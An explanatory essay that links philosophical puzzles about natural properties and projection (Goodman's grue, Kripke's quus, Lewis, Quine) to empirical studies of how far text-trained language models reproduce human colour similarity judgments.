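# Whether language models inherit human standards of similarity from human text

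## What is human-relative naturalness, and what would inheriting it mean?

Nearly everyone groups green things together, and likewise cups and birds. No one groups all the green things that somebody examines before 2030 with all the blue things that nobody examines before then, though logic allows that class too. Philosophers call a property *natural* when its instances really resemble one another, so that the property suits induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) and is a good candidate for what a word means. Naturalness is *human-relative* if it depends on human senses, interests and habits of grouping, and *mind-independent* if it belongs to the world regardless of who does the classifying.

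A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it, most of it written by people. If a model trains on text alone, its data includes no images of green things, but it does include the word "green" many millions of times, in sentences by people who share a sense of which things belong together. Researchers can measure, to some extent, how much of that shared sense the model acquires. How to interpret the measurements depends on an older problem in philosophy. Any finite record of how people use a word fits many different meanings, and something has to favour one of them.

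### Grue and quus

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) defines an object as *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a future date t, or if it is blue and no one observes it before t. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that someone dug up last year is grue because it is green and was observed before t.

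Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. All of them were examined before t, so they are all also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations differ over emeralds that stay in the ground until after t, which are green if the first is true and blue if the second is. Everyone predicts green, and Goodman asked what makes that prediction legitimate. He accepted David Hume's argument that nothing guarantees the future will resemble the past, but he wanted to know why people expect one resemblance to continue rather than the other when the data support both.

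Goodman answered the objection that "grue", unlike "green", has a date hidden in it by defining a partner word, *bleen*. It applies to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker "green" is the word with the date in it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reviews Goodman's attempts to break this symmetry using the form of the definitions, and they all fail in this way.

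Simplicity of wording does not settle the choice between hypotheses either. A theorist can always coin one symbol for the whole content of any theory and then state the theory in a single short line. Scorzato shows this with a made-up quantity that equals zero exactly when the theory holds. David Lewis had made the same point with a made-up predicate in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). So a preference for simple hypotheses is only as good as the vocabulary used to state them, and choosing that vocabulary was the original problem. Scorzato thinks that tying simplicity to what scientists can directly measure avoids this problem, but he also says that no solution to Goodman's riddle has won wide acceptance in seventy years.

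Saul Kripke made a similar argument about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has done many sums but, to keep the example small, never one with a number as large as 57. A function called *quus* gives x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both plus and quus. If the person is now asked for 68 + 57, the answer consistent with their past use of "+" is 125 if they meant plus and 5 if they meant quus.

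It doesn't help to say that the person learned a procedure, such as counting two heaps together, because the person has counted only finitely many times too, and "counting" has a matching perverse reading. Appealing to what the person would do with bigger numbers doesn't obviously help either. Lewis observes that someone who met a hard enough sum might give up and complain instead of adding or "quadding".

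The grue and quus puzzles both involve *projection*, which means extending a word or rule from known cases to new ones, though grue concerns which hypothesis to believe and quus concerns what a word already means. In both puzzles, the known cases don't determine how to extend the word or rule, yet people extend it in the same way.

### Where the standard might come from

Lewis thought that the world partly determines which properties are favoured. He begins by counting any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike, so merely sharing properties has no bearing on resemblance. Lewis therefore picks out an elite minority, the natural properties, which make things alike when shared and bear on what things cause. Naturalness comes in degrees.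 Unit electric charge is near the top, while being metallic is lower because it rests on a close-knit family of properties and not a single one.

Lewis uses naturalness to answer an argument of Hilary Putnam's. If the only constraint on what our words refer to were that our best total theory should come out true, then, given a consistent theory and a world with enough things in it, there would be countless ways to match words to classes of things so that every sentence of the theory is true. Most of them would be absurd. Lewis takes it as plain fact that words have fairly definite meanings, so he concludes that something else must constrain reference, and he looks for it in the things referred to. He holds that some candidates are more *eligible* than others because they are more natural. An interpretation on which a word stands for grue is to that extent worse than one on which it stands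 for blue. Philosophers now call this idea *reference magnetism*. Lewis weighs eligibility against how well an interpretation fits what speakers say and do.

Lewis treats quus the same way. Adding, unlike quadding, is a way of going on as before when the numbers get large. Quadding is, in his phrase, "worse by a disjunction". A person can mean quus, but only by doing something to bring it about, such as explicitly resolving to start quadding tomorrow. Otherwise, they mean addition by default. Lewis is emphatic that none of this is psychology. On his view, people do not make properties natural by taking an interest in them, and human thoughts have mostly natural contents because naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a thought at all, not because of a lucky fact about the brain.

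One difficulty is that everyday words name properties far below the top of Lewis's scale. Lewis himself doubts that any colour is a genuine universal (a single feature literally present in each of its instances), and "ripe" or "polite" must rank well below "green". It is far from clear that a scale anchored in physics would order such properties much as people do. Williams (2015), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, judges that Lewis's own use of naturalness has implausible commitments, and considers several repairs, including one under the heading "parochial eligibility". In the ordinary sense of the word, a parochial standard belongs to a particular community. Eddon and Meacham (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, try to rebuild several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, without natural properties. Other critics go further. According to the Stanford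 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Properties*, they hold that calling some properties more natural than others mistakes human concerns and purposes for a feature of the world.

W. V. Quine argues in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that a learner must have some standard of similarity before it can learn anything. He connects the grue puzzle with an innate human flair for natural kinds. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such prior spacing of qualities, Quine argues, the animal could never form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally similar to the rewarded one.

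Quine used natural selection to explain why the human standard works so well, but he thought people could move beyond it. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how a person's sense of similarity shifts and multiplies as they grow up, and is finally replaced in science by a similarity that depends on theory. So for Quine the standard starts out human-relative and becomes less so as inquiry goes on.

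The evolutionary story explains why people group things by green better than it shows that they are right to. Every green thing that mattered to anyone's ancestors turned up before t, so a creature with grue-like habits would have eaten the same fruit and avoided the same snakes. Buckner reads Quine's reassurance as pragmatic. On this reading, the innate groupings have earned some trust, but other groupings that no human would notice might support predictions just as well. He raises this now because of experiments he reports from 2019, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained image-recognition networks only on images altered to fool a classifier. These networks then classified ordinary photographs well. The features that fooled the classifier apparently carry real information, though people cannot see them. Buckner leaves open whether they are real aspects of the world or artefacts of the method,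 like lens flare in a photograph.

Goodman's own answer was the most deflationary. He favored "green" over "grue" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have often projected "green", and words that pick out the same things, but have hardly ever projected "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should choose the one with the better entrenched predicate. A new word can borrow entrenchment from more general words that cover it, which allows science to use new terms. As Buckner says, the record of past use might, for all this shows, reflect an accident of history. Goodman also disliked the term "natural kind" and preferred "relevant kind", because the kinds in question are habitual, traditional or devised for some purpose, and because musical works and types of machinery are kinds as much as species are. Hacking (2007) recounts this preference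 with approval in *Natural Kinds*.

What we should expect of a language model depends on which of these views is right. If Goodman is right, the standard is itself a record of practice, and a large body of text is very nearly that record, so a model that learned from it could learn the whole standard. If Quine is right, text contains the results of a human spacing of qualities but not the spacing itself, and the model must start with some spacing of its own, since nothing learns without one. That spacing comes from the model's design and training procedure, and there is no obvious reason for it to match the one that evolution gave to primates. If Lewis is right, a model might group things as people do without copying them, because some of the groupings exist in the world and any good enough learner could find them.

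### How a model learns from text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, of which large models have billions) so that the real token would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty for each token is

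loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding text).

Suppose the text is "the tomatoes were still hard and" and the next word is "green". A model that gives "green" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss over trillions of tokens. The result is a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text.

A model learns to treat some words as similar because doing so helps it predict text, even though no part of the training procedure refers to similarity. "Lime" and "olive" appear in many of the same contexts, so a model that handles them partly alike can use what it learned about one to predict text about the other. This is already projection, and it raises Goodman's problem in a very literal form, because every training corpus has a cutoff date, all its uses of "green" come before that date, and the model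 has to handle later uses of the word.

Inside the model, each token becomes an *embedding*, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents a word or passage. Researchers can measure how close two words are by the distance or angle between their embeddings. A common measure is the cosine of the angle, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. With only two numbers per word, (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8, while (2, 1) and (1, −2) have a cosine of 0. A model recomputes its embeddings at every stage of processing, taking the surrounding words into account, so "green" has no single embedding, and results can depend on which stage a researcher uses.

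Few people use base models directly. Companies put them through *post-training*, the later training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. One common step is instruction tuning, where the model trains on examples of requests with good answers. Another is *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score from human raters, an automatic check or another model. From then on, the training rewards something other than predicting what people wrote. It could change how a model answers questions about similarity while leaving its embeddings mostly as they were, or it could change both.

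### Comparing two similarity structures

A *similarity structure* is the overall pattern of which items a person, a group or a model treats as more alike than others. The most direct way to measure one is to ask for ratings, such as how alike a cup and a mug are on a scale from 1 to 7. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 3. The *odd-one-out task* avoids this problem by showing three items and asking which is least like the other two. Choosing the odd one out amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair.

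Take cup, mug and spoon, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the underlying similarities are 3.0 for cup and mug, 1.5 for cup and spoon, and 1.0 for mug and spoon. Cup and mug are the closest pair, so spoon is the odd one out. To allow for people not always agreeing, a standard scoring rule turns each similarity s into e^s and divides by the total for the three pairs:

| Closest pair | Similarity s | e^s | Odd one out | Predicted share of answers |
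|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 3.0 | 20.1 | spoon | 74% |
| cup, spoon | 1.5 | 4.5 | mug | 16% |
| mug, spoon | 1.0 | 2.7 | cup | 10% |

A researcher can also run this backwards. Given enough answers over enough triples, whether from people or a model, a computer can search for the similarities that best predict those answers, and so recover a whole similarity structure from choices alone.

The example also shows why a raw score can understate how well a model does. If 74% of people pick the spoon, no predictor can match individual answers to this item more than 74% of the time. This limit, set by how much people disagree with one another, is called the *noise ceiling*. Guessing matches a third of the answers, so a model that matches 60% has covered about two thirds of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

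*Representational similarity analysis* compares two structures as wholes. The researcher takes one set of items, makes a table of the distances between every pair for people and another for the model, and correlates the two tables. Because the method compares only patterns of distance, it works even though people's judgments and a model's embeddings are in different units and have no parts in common. The result is a single number for *human-likeness*, meaning how closely the model's judgments or internal structure match people's.

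A model can have a high rank correlation with human judgments and still disagree with people about an important comparison. Robin, penguin, bat and trout make six pairs. If people rate robin and penguin as most similar and robin and bat next, and a model reverses those two but orders the other four as people do, the rank correlation is 0.94. Yet the model has placed the robin closer to the bat than to the penguin, which is the comparison that matters for whether "bird" extends to penguins. Broad contrasts also inflate the correlation. If the set includes hammers and lettuces, almost any system that separates tools from vegetables will do well. A correlation over many unlike items is therefore weaker evidence than the same correlation over items that are hard to tell apart.

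### Reporting, organising and projecting

"The model has inherited human standards of similarity" could mean at least three things, and different experiments bear on each.

A model may *report* human similarity judgments, meaning that its answers agree with people's when it is asked how alike two things are or which of three is the odd one out.

A language model may *organise* its own processing by human standards of similarity. The internal evidence for this would be that distances among the model's embeddings follow human judgements of similarity. For the claim to have much force, those distances must also affect what the model does.

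Or a language model may *project* words by human standards of similarity. Given a new word with a few examples, or a familiar word and an unfamiliar case, the model extends the word to the same cases people would.

A model that can report human similarity judgments may not organise its own representations by them, because human text is full of remarks about what resembles what. A person blind from birth can learn from conversation that scarlet is close to crimson and far from navy. A model could in principle store thousands of such facts, as it stores the capitals of countries, and answer correctly from them without using them when it handles scarlet things in a story or a sum. Real models are probably not this simple, but correct answers alone cannot rule it out, so researchers also examine models' internal representations.

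Reporting does not entail projecting either, for a reason related to grue. Suppose a teacher calls three green cups "daxes" and then holds up a green bowl and a blue cup. A learner may agree with everyone else about how similar all five objects are and still not know which of the two is a dax, because similarity ratings don't settle whether colour or shape matters for this word. Any list of ratings is also finite. If a model matches people on every item in a test, it may share their standard, but the results fit equally well with it sharing that standard only on similar items and following a different one elsewhere. The practical remedy is to test on cases far from anything in the training text, though no number of tests can completely rule out the second possibility.

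Organising and projecting also differ, though less. Researchers can often use a simple formula to recover information from a model's embeddings that the model doesn't use to produce its output. To show that the model does use the information, they have to alter the embeddings and see whether the output changes to match. Failures can also mislead, because a base model that has never learned to answer questionnaires may do badly at reporting but still extend words perfectly well in running text.

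These findings matter to different degrees on each philosopher's theory. Quine's spacing of qualities is a fact about how a learner generalises from what it has met, so internal organisation matters most on his view, provided that it governs what the model does next. For Lewis, what a speaker's words mean depends on fit with use, and on which candidate meaning is more natural where use leaves the matter open. On that account, a model that called things "green" just as people do, in new cases as well as old, would have a strong claim to mean green by it, whatever its embeddings looked like. If it differed from people in new cases, that would be the positive evidence Lewis requires to overturn the default interpretation. Goodman's view also depends on projection, which is how a speaker extends a word to new cases. Similarity ratings are by far the easiest evidence to collect, but whether a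 speaker can recite the right ones matters little on any of these theories.

The word "inherit" adds a causal claim, that the model got its standard of similarity from human habits of grouping, by way of text. Agreement between the model and people isn't enough to show this, because they might agree after learning from the same world, the people directly and the model through their descriptions of it. We can distinguish the two explanations by looking at groupings peculiar to humans, which a learner with other senses and interests would have had no reason to arrive at.

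## How much of human colour similarity can be learned from text?

Colour is a good first test because psychologists have measured which colours look alike to people since at least the 1950s, three numbers can specify any colour on a screen, and a model trained only on text has had no visual input. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2021 to 2024, so their models are several generations old. That matters less than usual here because the question is what text contains. If an old model recovers human colour similarity from text, the information must be there, but a model that fails may just have been too small to learn it.

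### Colour words inside text-only models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models from around 2019 that learn by restoring hidden words or spotting replaced ones. These models don't hold conversations, so the researchers worked directly with the models' embeddings.

To measure human colour similarity, they used a survey that collected 51 American English names for each of 330 standard colour samples (Munsell chips). They placed each chip in CIELAB, a system of colour coordinates in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. The position of "purple" was the average position of the chips that people called purple. For the models, they put each of the 18 most common colour words into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is purple" and "I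 have a purple skirt", and averaged the embeddings for each word.

The researchers compared the two tables of distances using Kendall's τ, which is based on whether, given two pairs of colours, the same pair is closer in both tables. τ is the share of comparisons where the tables match minus the share where they differ. BERT's best layer (stage of processing) reached 0.24 on these sentences, so it ordered about 62% of the comparisons as CIELAB does, where chance is 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

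The effect is real but small. fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding, reached 0.23. The agreement was also coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the furthest include "olive" and "black", but within such clusters BERT's ordering didn't consistently follow the human one.

A second test gave much higher figures. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a chip's CIELAB coordinates from embeddings, and checked it on held-out chips. With BERT's embeddings it explained about three quarters of the variation, after subtracting what the same method achieves with shuffled colours. But chips have no embeddings of their own, so each was given a blend of the embeddings of the words people used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. If 40 people call a chip blue and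 11 call it purple, the blend is 40 parts "blue" to 11 parts "purple". Those proportions come from people looking at the chips, and they already locate each chip fairly well. A linear formula could probably recover them from blends of any clearly different word embeddings, even ones with no colour structure. This would explain why simple counts of which words occur together scored nearly as well (0.70 to 0.72) as BERT (0.76). The first test is therefore the better guide to what the models had learned.

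On the first test, the large version of BERT scored 0.24 and four smaller versions scored between 0.08 and 0.16, so even the large one had probably not learned everything about colour similarity that can be learned from text.

Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", fitted CIELAB worse than others. Words that often modify a noun directly, and that modify many different nouns, fitted better. Explicit statements such as "the banana is yellow" gave no special advantage. The information about colour similarity therefore seems to come mostly from ordinary description spread over many sentences. Warm colours also fitted better than cool ones. Gibson and colleagues (2017) found that people in many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because objects that matter to people tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool.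 Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this human bias carries over into text.

### From colour words to colour codes

A model might have the right relations between colour words but no way to connect the words to actual colours. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few dozen examples could supply that connection. They used GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, and four smaller GPT-2 models. They described colours by RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour on a screen, each from 0 to 255.

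Each prompt listed 63 RGB codes with their colour names. Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 all came from one region of colour space, such as the reds. The model then had to name a code from a different region, such as navy blue. In Patel and Pavlick's results table, GPT-3's first answer was right 23% of the time, although they write "over 40%" in the text. The GPT-2 models were right 6% to 11% of the time. GPT-3's answers were an average RGB distance of 96 from the correct colour, compared with 175 for a colour word picked at random.

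The web has many tables that pair colour codes with names, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. To check this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that "red" named a different region but every colour kept its relations to the rest. A memorised table would be useless for the rotated colours, but GPT-3 still scored 21%. When they assigned the names to codes at random, which also destroyed the relations, it scored 11%.

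This rules out simple memorisation, but a model could still succeed by copying names from the prompt. The scoring accepted part of a name, so "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". A model could find the code in the prompt with the most similar numbers, copy its name, and be marked correct if that name was part of the right answer. Copying would work equally well in the rotated space and fail in the random one, which matches the results. Patel and Pavlick found the same trends, with lower accuracy, when they required the exact name. This is better evidence because the prompt doesn't contain the exact names of the test colours.

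### Ratings across six senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly for similarity ratings, covering colour and five other kinds of sensory judgment. Each prompt explained the task, gave three example pairs with their human ratings, and asked for a rating between 0 and 1 for a new pair. In one colour example, two oranges, #ff5700 and #ff9b00, had a rating of 0.76. The researchers collected ten ratings of every pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with human data.

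| Judgment | Items | Description in the prompt | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | frequency in hertz | .92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | 14 colours of the spectrum | hex code | .89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | decibels | .89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | phonetic symbol | .57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | name | .54 | GPT-3.5 |
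| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | name | .42 | GPT-3.5 |

In the journal version of the paper, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of .84 for colour instead of .89, and the other correlations are the same.

The three highest figures are for the three tests in which the prompt described the items by numbers. For loudness, a model could do well by subtracting one decibel value from the other, so the .89 is poor evidence that it has learned how anything sounds. The lower figures aren't all failures, because people disagree a good deal about some of the items. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human participants into two groups and compared their judgments of consonants, the reliability was only .63, so GPT-4's .57 is close to the noise ceiling. For pitch the reliability was .95, and GPT-4 was close to that too.

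Pitch is more interesting than loudness because subtracting one value from the other doesn't reproduce human similarity judgements. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than notes slightly closer together. The models' ratings show the same jump in similarity at exactly twelve semitones, which is one octave. When the researchers turned GPT-3's ratings into a spatial map, the notes formed a spiral that completed one turn per octave, as in the standard psychological model of pitch. A model might get this from tables that convert frequencies into note names, so the researchers shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone, to values that such tables don't list. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings rose slightly, to .95.

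When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 correctly mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 pairs with a 2:1 ratio, and it used the word "articulation" in 78% of its explanations for consonants. Both terms appear in textbooks on music theory and phonetics. A model's explanation need not reflect how it produced the rating, but this vocabulary is consistent with some of the likeness being only *reporting*. For colour, GPT-4 may even be repeating the human ratings themselves, which come from a 1954 study by Gösta Ekman that others have reprinted and so could have been in its training data. The pitch and consonant ratings were new and could not have been.

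Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much people's writing reveals about perception. That seems right if the ratings come from that writing, but the colour ratings could have another source.

### What the digits already contain

A hex code is an RGB code in base 16. #FFA500, a standard orange, consists of the numbers FF, A5 and 00, which are 255, 165 and 0 in ordinary notation. That means full red, a fair amount of green and no blue. The distance between two colours in RGB is the square root of the summed squared differences between the three numbers. Starting from red (#FF0000):

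- orange (#FFA500) is √(0² + 165² + 0²) = 165 away
- violet (#8000FF) is √(127² + 0² + 255²) = 285 away
- blue (#0000FF) is √(255² + 0² + 255²) = 361 away

Most people would put these three in the same order, so a system that compares only digits and knows nothing about how colours look would produce a partly human ordering. (It is only partly human because, by this measure, pure green is exactly as far from red as blue is.) Any study that gives a model hex or RGB codes has this problem.

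The best measurement of how much of human colour similarity can be learned from text comes from Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They used similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the colours as hex codes, with no human ratings as examples, and also calculated distances between the colours directly from RGB and CIELAB.

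They compared the results in two ways. One was an ordinary rank correlation. The other threw away the labels. Imagine two lists of distances between the same towns, but without the towns' names, and an algorithm that tries to work out which town is which from the distances alone. If it succeeds, the two structures must agree in detail, and not just in putting the reds in one place and the blues in another. Formally, the algorithm looks for the matching Γ that minimises

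Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

summed over all i, j, k and l, where D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in people's ratings, D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the model's, and Γ_ik is the weight with which the algorithm matches i to k.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 |
| CIELAB distance | .71 | 4 |
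| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 |
| RGB distance | .60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | .57 | 7 |

Chance would match one colour. The correlations show that the confound is serious. Plain arithmetic on the digits produces similarities that correlate with human judgements at .60, about the same as GPT-3.5's, and a formula designed by vision scientists reaches .71. GPT-4's correlation of .77 looks unimpressive by comparison. The matching results look completely different, and Kawakita and colleagues conclude that neither GPT model was simply reporting RGB or CIELAB distances.

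That conclusion holds, but the contrast between 85 and 4 probably exaggerates how much better GPT-4 is. The algorithm compares the sizes of distances as well as their order. Once two colours look completely different to people, moving them further apart makes no difference, so human ratings bunch at the top of the scale. Abdou and colleagues built this levelling off into their own colour measure for that reason. Distances from a raw colour formula don't bunch in this way, so the formula would do worse under the algorithm even if it ranked every pair correctly. GPT-4 could in principle be combining digit arithmetic with a human way of using rating scales.

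A cleaner way to deal with the digits is to remove them, as Marjieh and colleagues did in their journal version. When they replaced each hex code with the nearest standard colour name from web design, GPT-4's correlation with people only fell from .84 to .79. When they instead gave GPT-4 the words that each colour brought to people's minds, the correlation was .53. Each standard colour name has an official hex code, so a model could still recall the code and calculate with it. That seems unlikely when the model is producing only a single number, and the word associations mostly rule it out anyway.

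They also replaced the hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, and the ratings still formed a colour wheel. This does not remove the confound, because distances in CIELAB are meant to match perceived differences. The digits the model sees are therefore an even better guide to human similarity than those in hex codes.

The studies that avoid the confound are therefore Abdou and colleagues' and the two word-based tests by Marjieh and colleagues, and they show that text carries information about human colour similarity. GPT-4's answers reproduce this similarity very well from colour names, but the embeddings of BERT and its relatives are organised by it only weakly and coarsely. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 is far bigger, and size also made a difference among the versions of BERT. However, no one outside OpenAI could check GPT-4's embeddings, as Kawakita and colleagues point out, so it remains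 unclear whether they share the structure of its answers.

### Naming 330 chips in two languages

Two colours can be quite similar and still have different names, so naming, unlike similarity ratings, tests whether a model puts the boundaries between colour words where people do. Marjieh and colleagues showed the 330 Munsell chips to 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, who chose a name for each from a list of 15. The GPT models did the same task with hex codes instead of chips.

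To compare two sets of names, the researchers looked at every pair of chips and checked whether both sets put the pair under one name, or both put it under two. Even random naming would agree on many pairs, so they used the *adjusted Rand index*, which corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two sets of names agree on 85% of pairs and random sets would agree on 75%, the index is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Identical groupings score 1.

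In English, GPT-4's agreement with the human participants was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for GPT-3. The same participants scored 0.73 and 0.75 against two earlier laboratory studies of English speakers, so GPT-4 agreed with people much less closely than the groups of people agreed with each other. It also misplaced some colour boundaries. For example, "turquoise" was its main name for 46 chips, but people preferred it for only 15.

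GPT-4's naming also got worse when the researchers described the same chips by CIELAB coordinates, although its similarity ratings had held up under the same change. The naming seems to rely partly on web pages that list hex codes beside colour names. If the model located each colour in a colour space and then named the region, the choice of coordinates should matter less.

The Russian results are harder to explain away. Russian has no single everyday word for blue. *Siniy* covers the darker blues and *goluboy* the lighter ones. When Marjieh and colleagues prompted GPT-4 in Russian, it made the same distinction, but its boundary was too far towards the dark end. It used *siniy* as the main name for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It also separated violet from lilac roughly as they did. GPT-3.5 also distinguished the two blues.

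The hex codes were identical in Russian and English, so their digits can't explain the difference. The physics of light and the workings of the eye can't explain it either. Russian and English speakers use words differently, so this is the most direct evidence from colour that models pick up a particular community's way of grouping things. A sensible set of colour categories would be much weaker evidence, because networks that invent their own words to communicate about colours also arrive at efficient colour names.

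### The colours of lemons, justice and made-up words

People also associate colours with things and ideas. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, had GPT-4 rate how strongly each of 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice", goes with each of 71 colours. They compared its ratings with ratings from 720 students.

The digits in a hex code can't help much here, because nothing about #FFFF00 points to lemons, so a model has to learn which codes go with which words. Mukherjee and colleagues explain how it could learn this from text. Web pages contain code that sets the colours of their graphics, and this code sits among the words on the page, so a drawing of a lemon may put a precise yellow a few lines away from the word "lemon". Training on web text can therefore give a model something like a link between words and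 exact colours, without any image of the colours. People have no equivalent of this route, which also differs from the everyday descriptions that BERT learned from.

The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's averaged .67 over the 70 concepts, compared with .93 between two halves of the human sample. It ranged from .08 for the worst concept to .93 for the best, and varied even among fruits, from .90 for apple to .61 for strawberry. Averaging ten ratings from GPT-4 raised the overall correlation only to .69. GPT-4 did worse on concepts that people associate with a broad spread of colours. Once the researchers took this into account, whether a concept was concrete or abstract made no significant difference.

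This is one of the few results that researchers have extended to newer models. In the journal version, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) repeated their core analyses with two families of open models, Qwen-3 and OpenCLIP, to check that the findings didn't depend on GPT-4. They also used GPT-4's ratings to build colour schemes for charts. People could work out what the colours stood for, in some cases better than with schemes based on human ratings, so the gap between .67 and .93 did little harm, at least for this purpose.

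In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. To test whether people understand colour metaphors through the statistics of language or through experience of colour, they chose words with no established colour: school subjects, numbers, emotions and invented words like "gricker". Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, an article from Stanford's business school, reports that more than 500 men with typical colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men picked the best and worst match for each word from a dozen colours. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions, each more than 100 times.

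For any given word, 20% to 40% of the men chose the same colour, compared with the 8% (one in twelve) expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was also consistent, but it often chose different colours from the men. Both associated mathematics with blue, but for "gricker", people most often chose grey, while GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose green. Overall, colour-blind and colour-seeing men shared more associations with each other than either group did with the model.

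The model did worst when asked for the opposite of its own colour association or for the meaning of an unfamiliar metaphor. It often failed to give a coherent answer, according to the abstract of *Statistical or Embodied?*. (USC Chan, one researcher's university division, gives "it was a very pink party" as an example of the unfamiliar metaphors.) For the opposite of mathematics, people most often said pink, and GPT-3.5 said purple. Neither is opposite blue on a colour wheel, so this item is better evidence that people share a convention than that they reason correctly about colour. Nadler and colleagues also had professional painters explain their choices, and the painters drew on their own experience of colour more than anyone else did.

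Nadler and Guilbeault take this as a sign that reasoning about colour depends on perceiving it, and that more text alone probably won't close the gap. The evidence for that is fairly thin. GPT-3.5 was a weak model for this purpose even when the study appeared. In Kawakita and colleagues' matching test, it got 11 colours right and GPT-4 got 85. Colour-blind men also share far more with other men than partial colour vision. They went to the same schools, for example, where they may well have learned to associate mathematics with blue because the subject's folder was blue.

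The two studies that included colour-blind people give opposite results. In judging which of 93 colours look alike, even GPT-3.5 (.62) was slightly closer to people with typical vision than colour-blind people were (.57). But colour-blind men were closer than GPT-3.5 in picking colours for abstract words. Judging patches depends heavily on the eyes, so a model trained on typical viewers' descriptions can match their judgements better than a person who sees differently. Picking a colour for a word like "gricker" depends on something else that people share and GPT-3.5 lacked. This could be experience of colour, as Nadler and Guilbeault think, or the sound of the word, which isn't part of a text model's input.

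The choice of green may also have little to do with the word. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested newer models on a board game in which players guess a colour from a clue. Nonsense clues, included as a baseline, showed that the models were biased towards certain colours. Their mistakes on real words often reflected the same bias rather than a wrongly learned meaning. GPT-4's 46 turquoise chips could have a similar cause, though no one seems to have tested that.

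### Models that see, and people who don't

Adding images has so far made surprisingly little difference, though it should help if text lacked something important about colour similarity. Abdou and colleagues tested two models trained on images or video as well as text, and found no major differences from the text-only ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI also trained on images, beat the average of the older models by .15 on colour. But its lead was .16 on both pitch and taste, where images are no use, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to its richer training on text. When they showed GPT-4 the actual colours as images, its correlation with people was .77, lower than with hex codes (.84) and about the same as with colour names (.79). Kawakita and colleagues also got a slightly lower matching rate with images.

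More recent work on colour similarity has concentrated on vision models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, which suggests that CLIP comes closest to human similarity judgments. CLIP learns by matching images to human-written captions. The captions may explain the result, but CLIP differs from the other networks in many ways, and we can't tell from this one ranking which difference is responsible.

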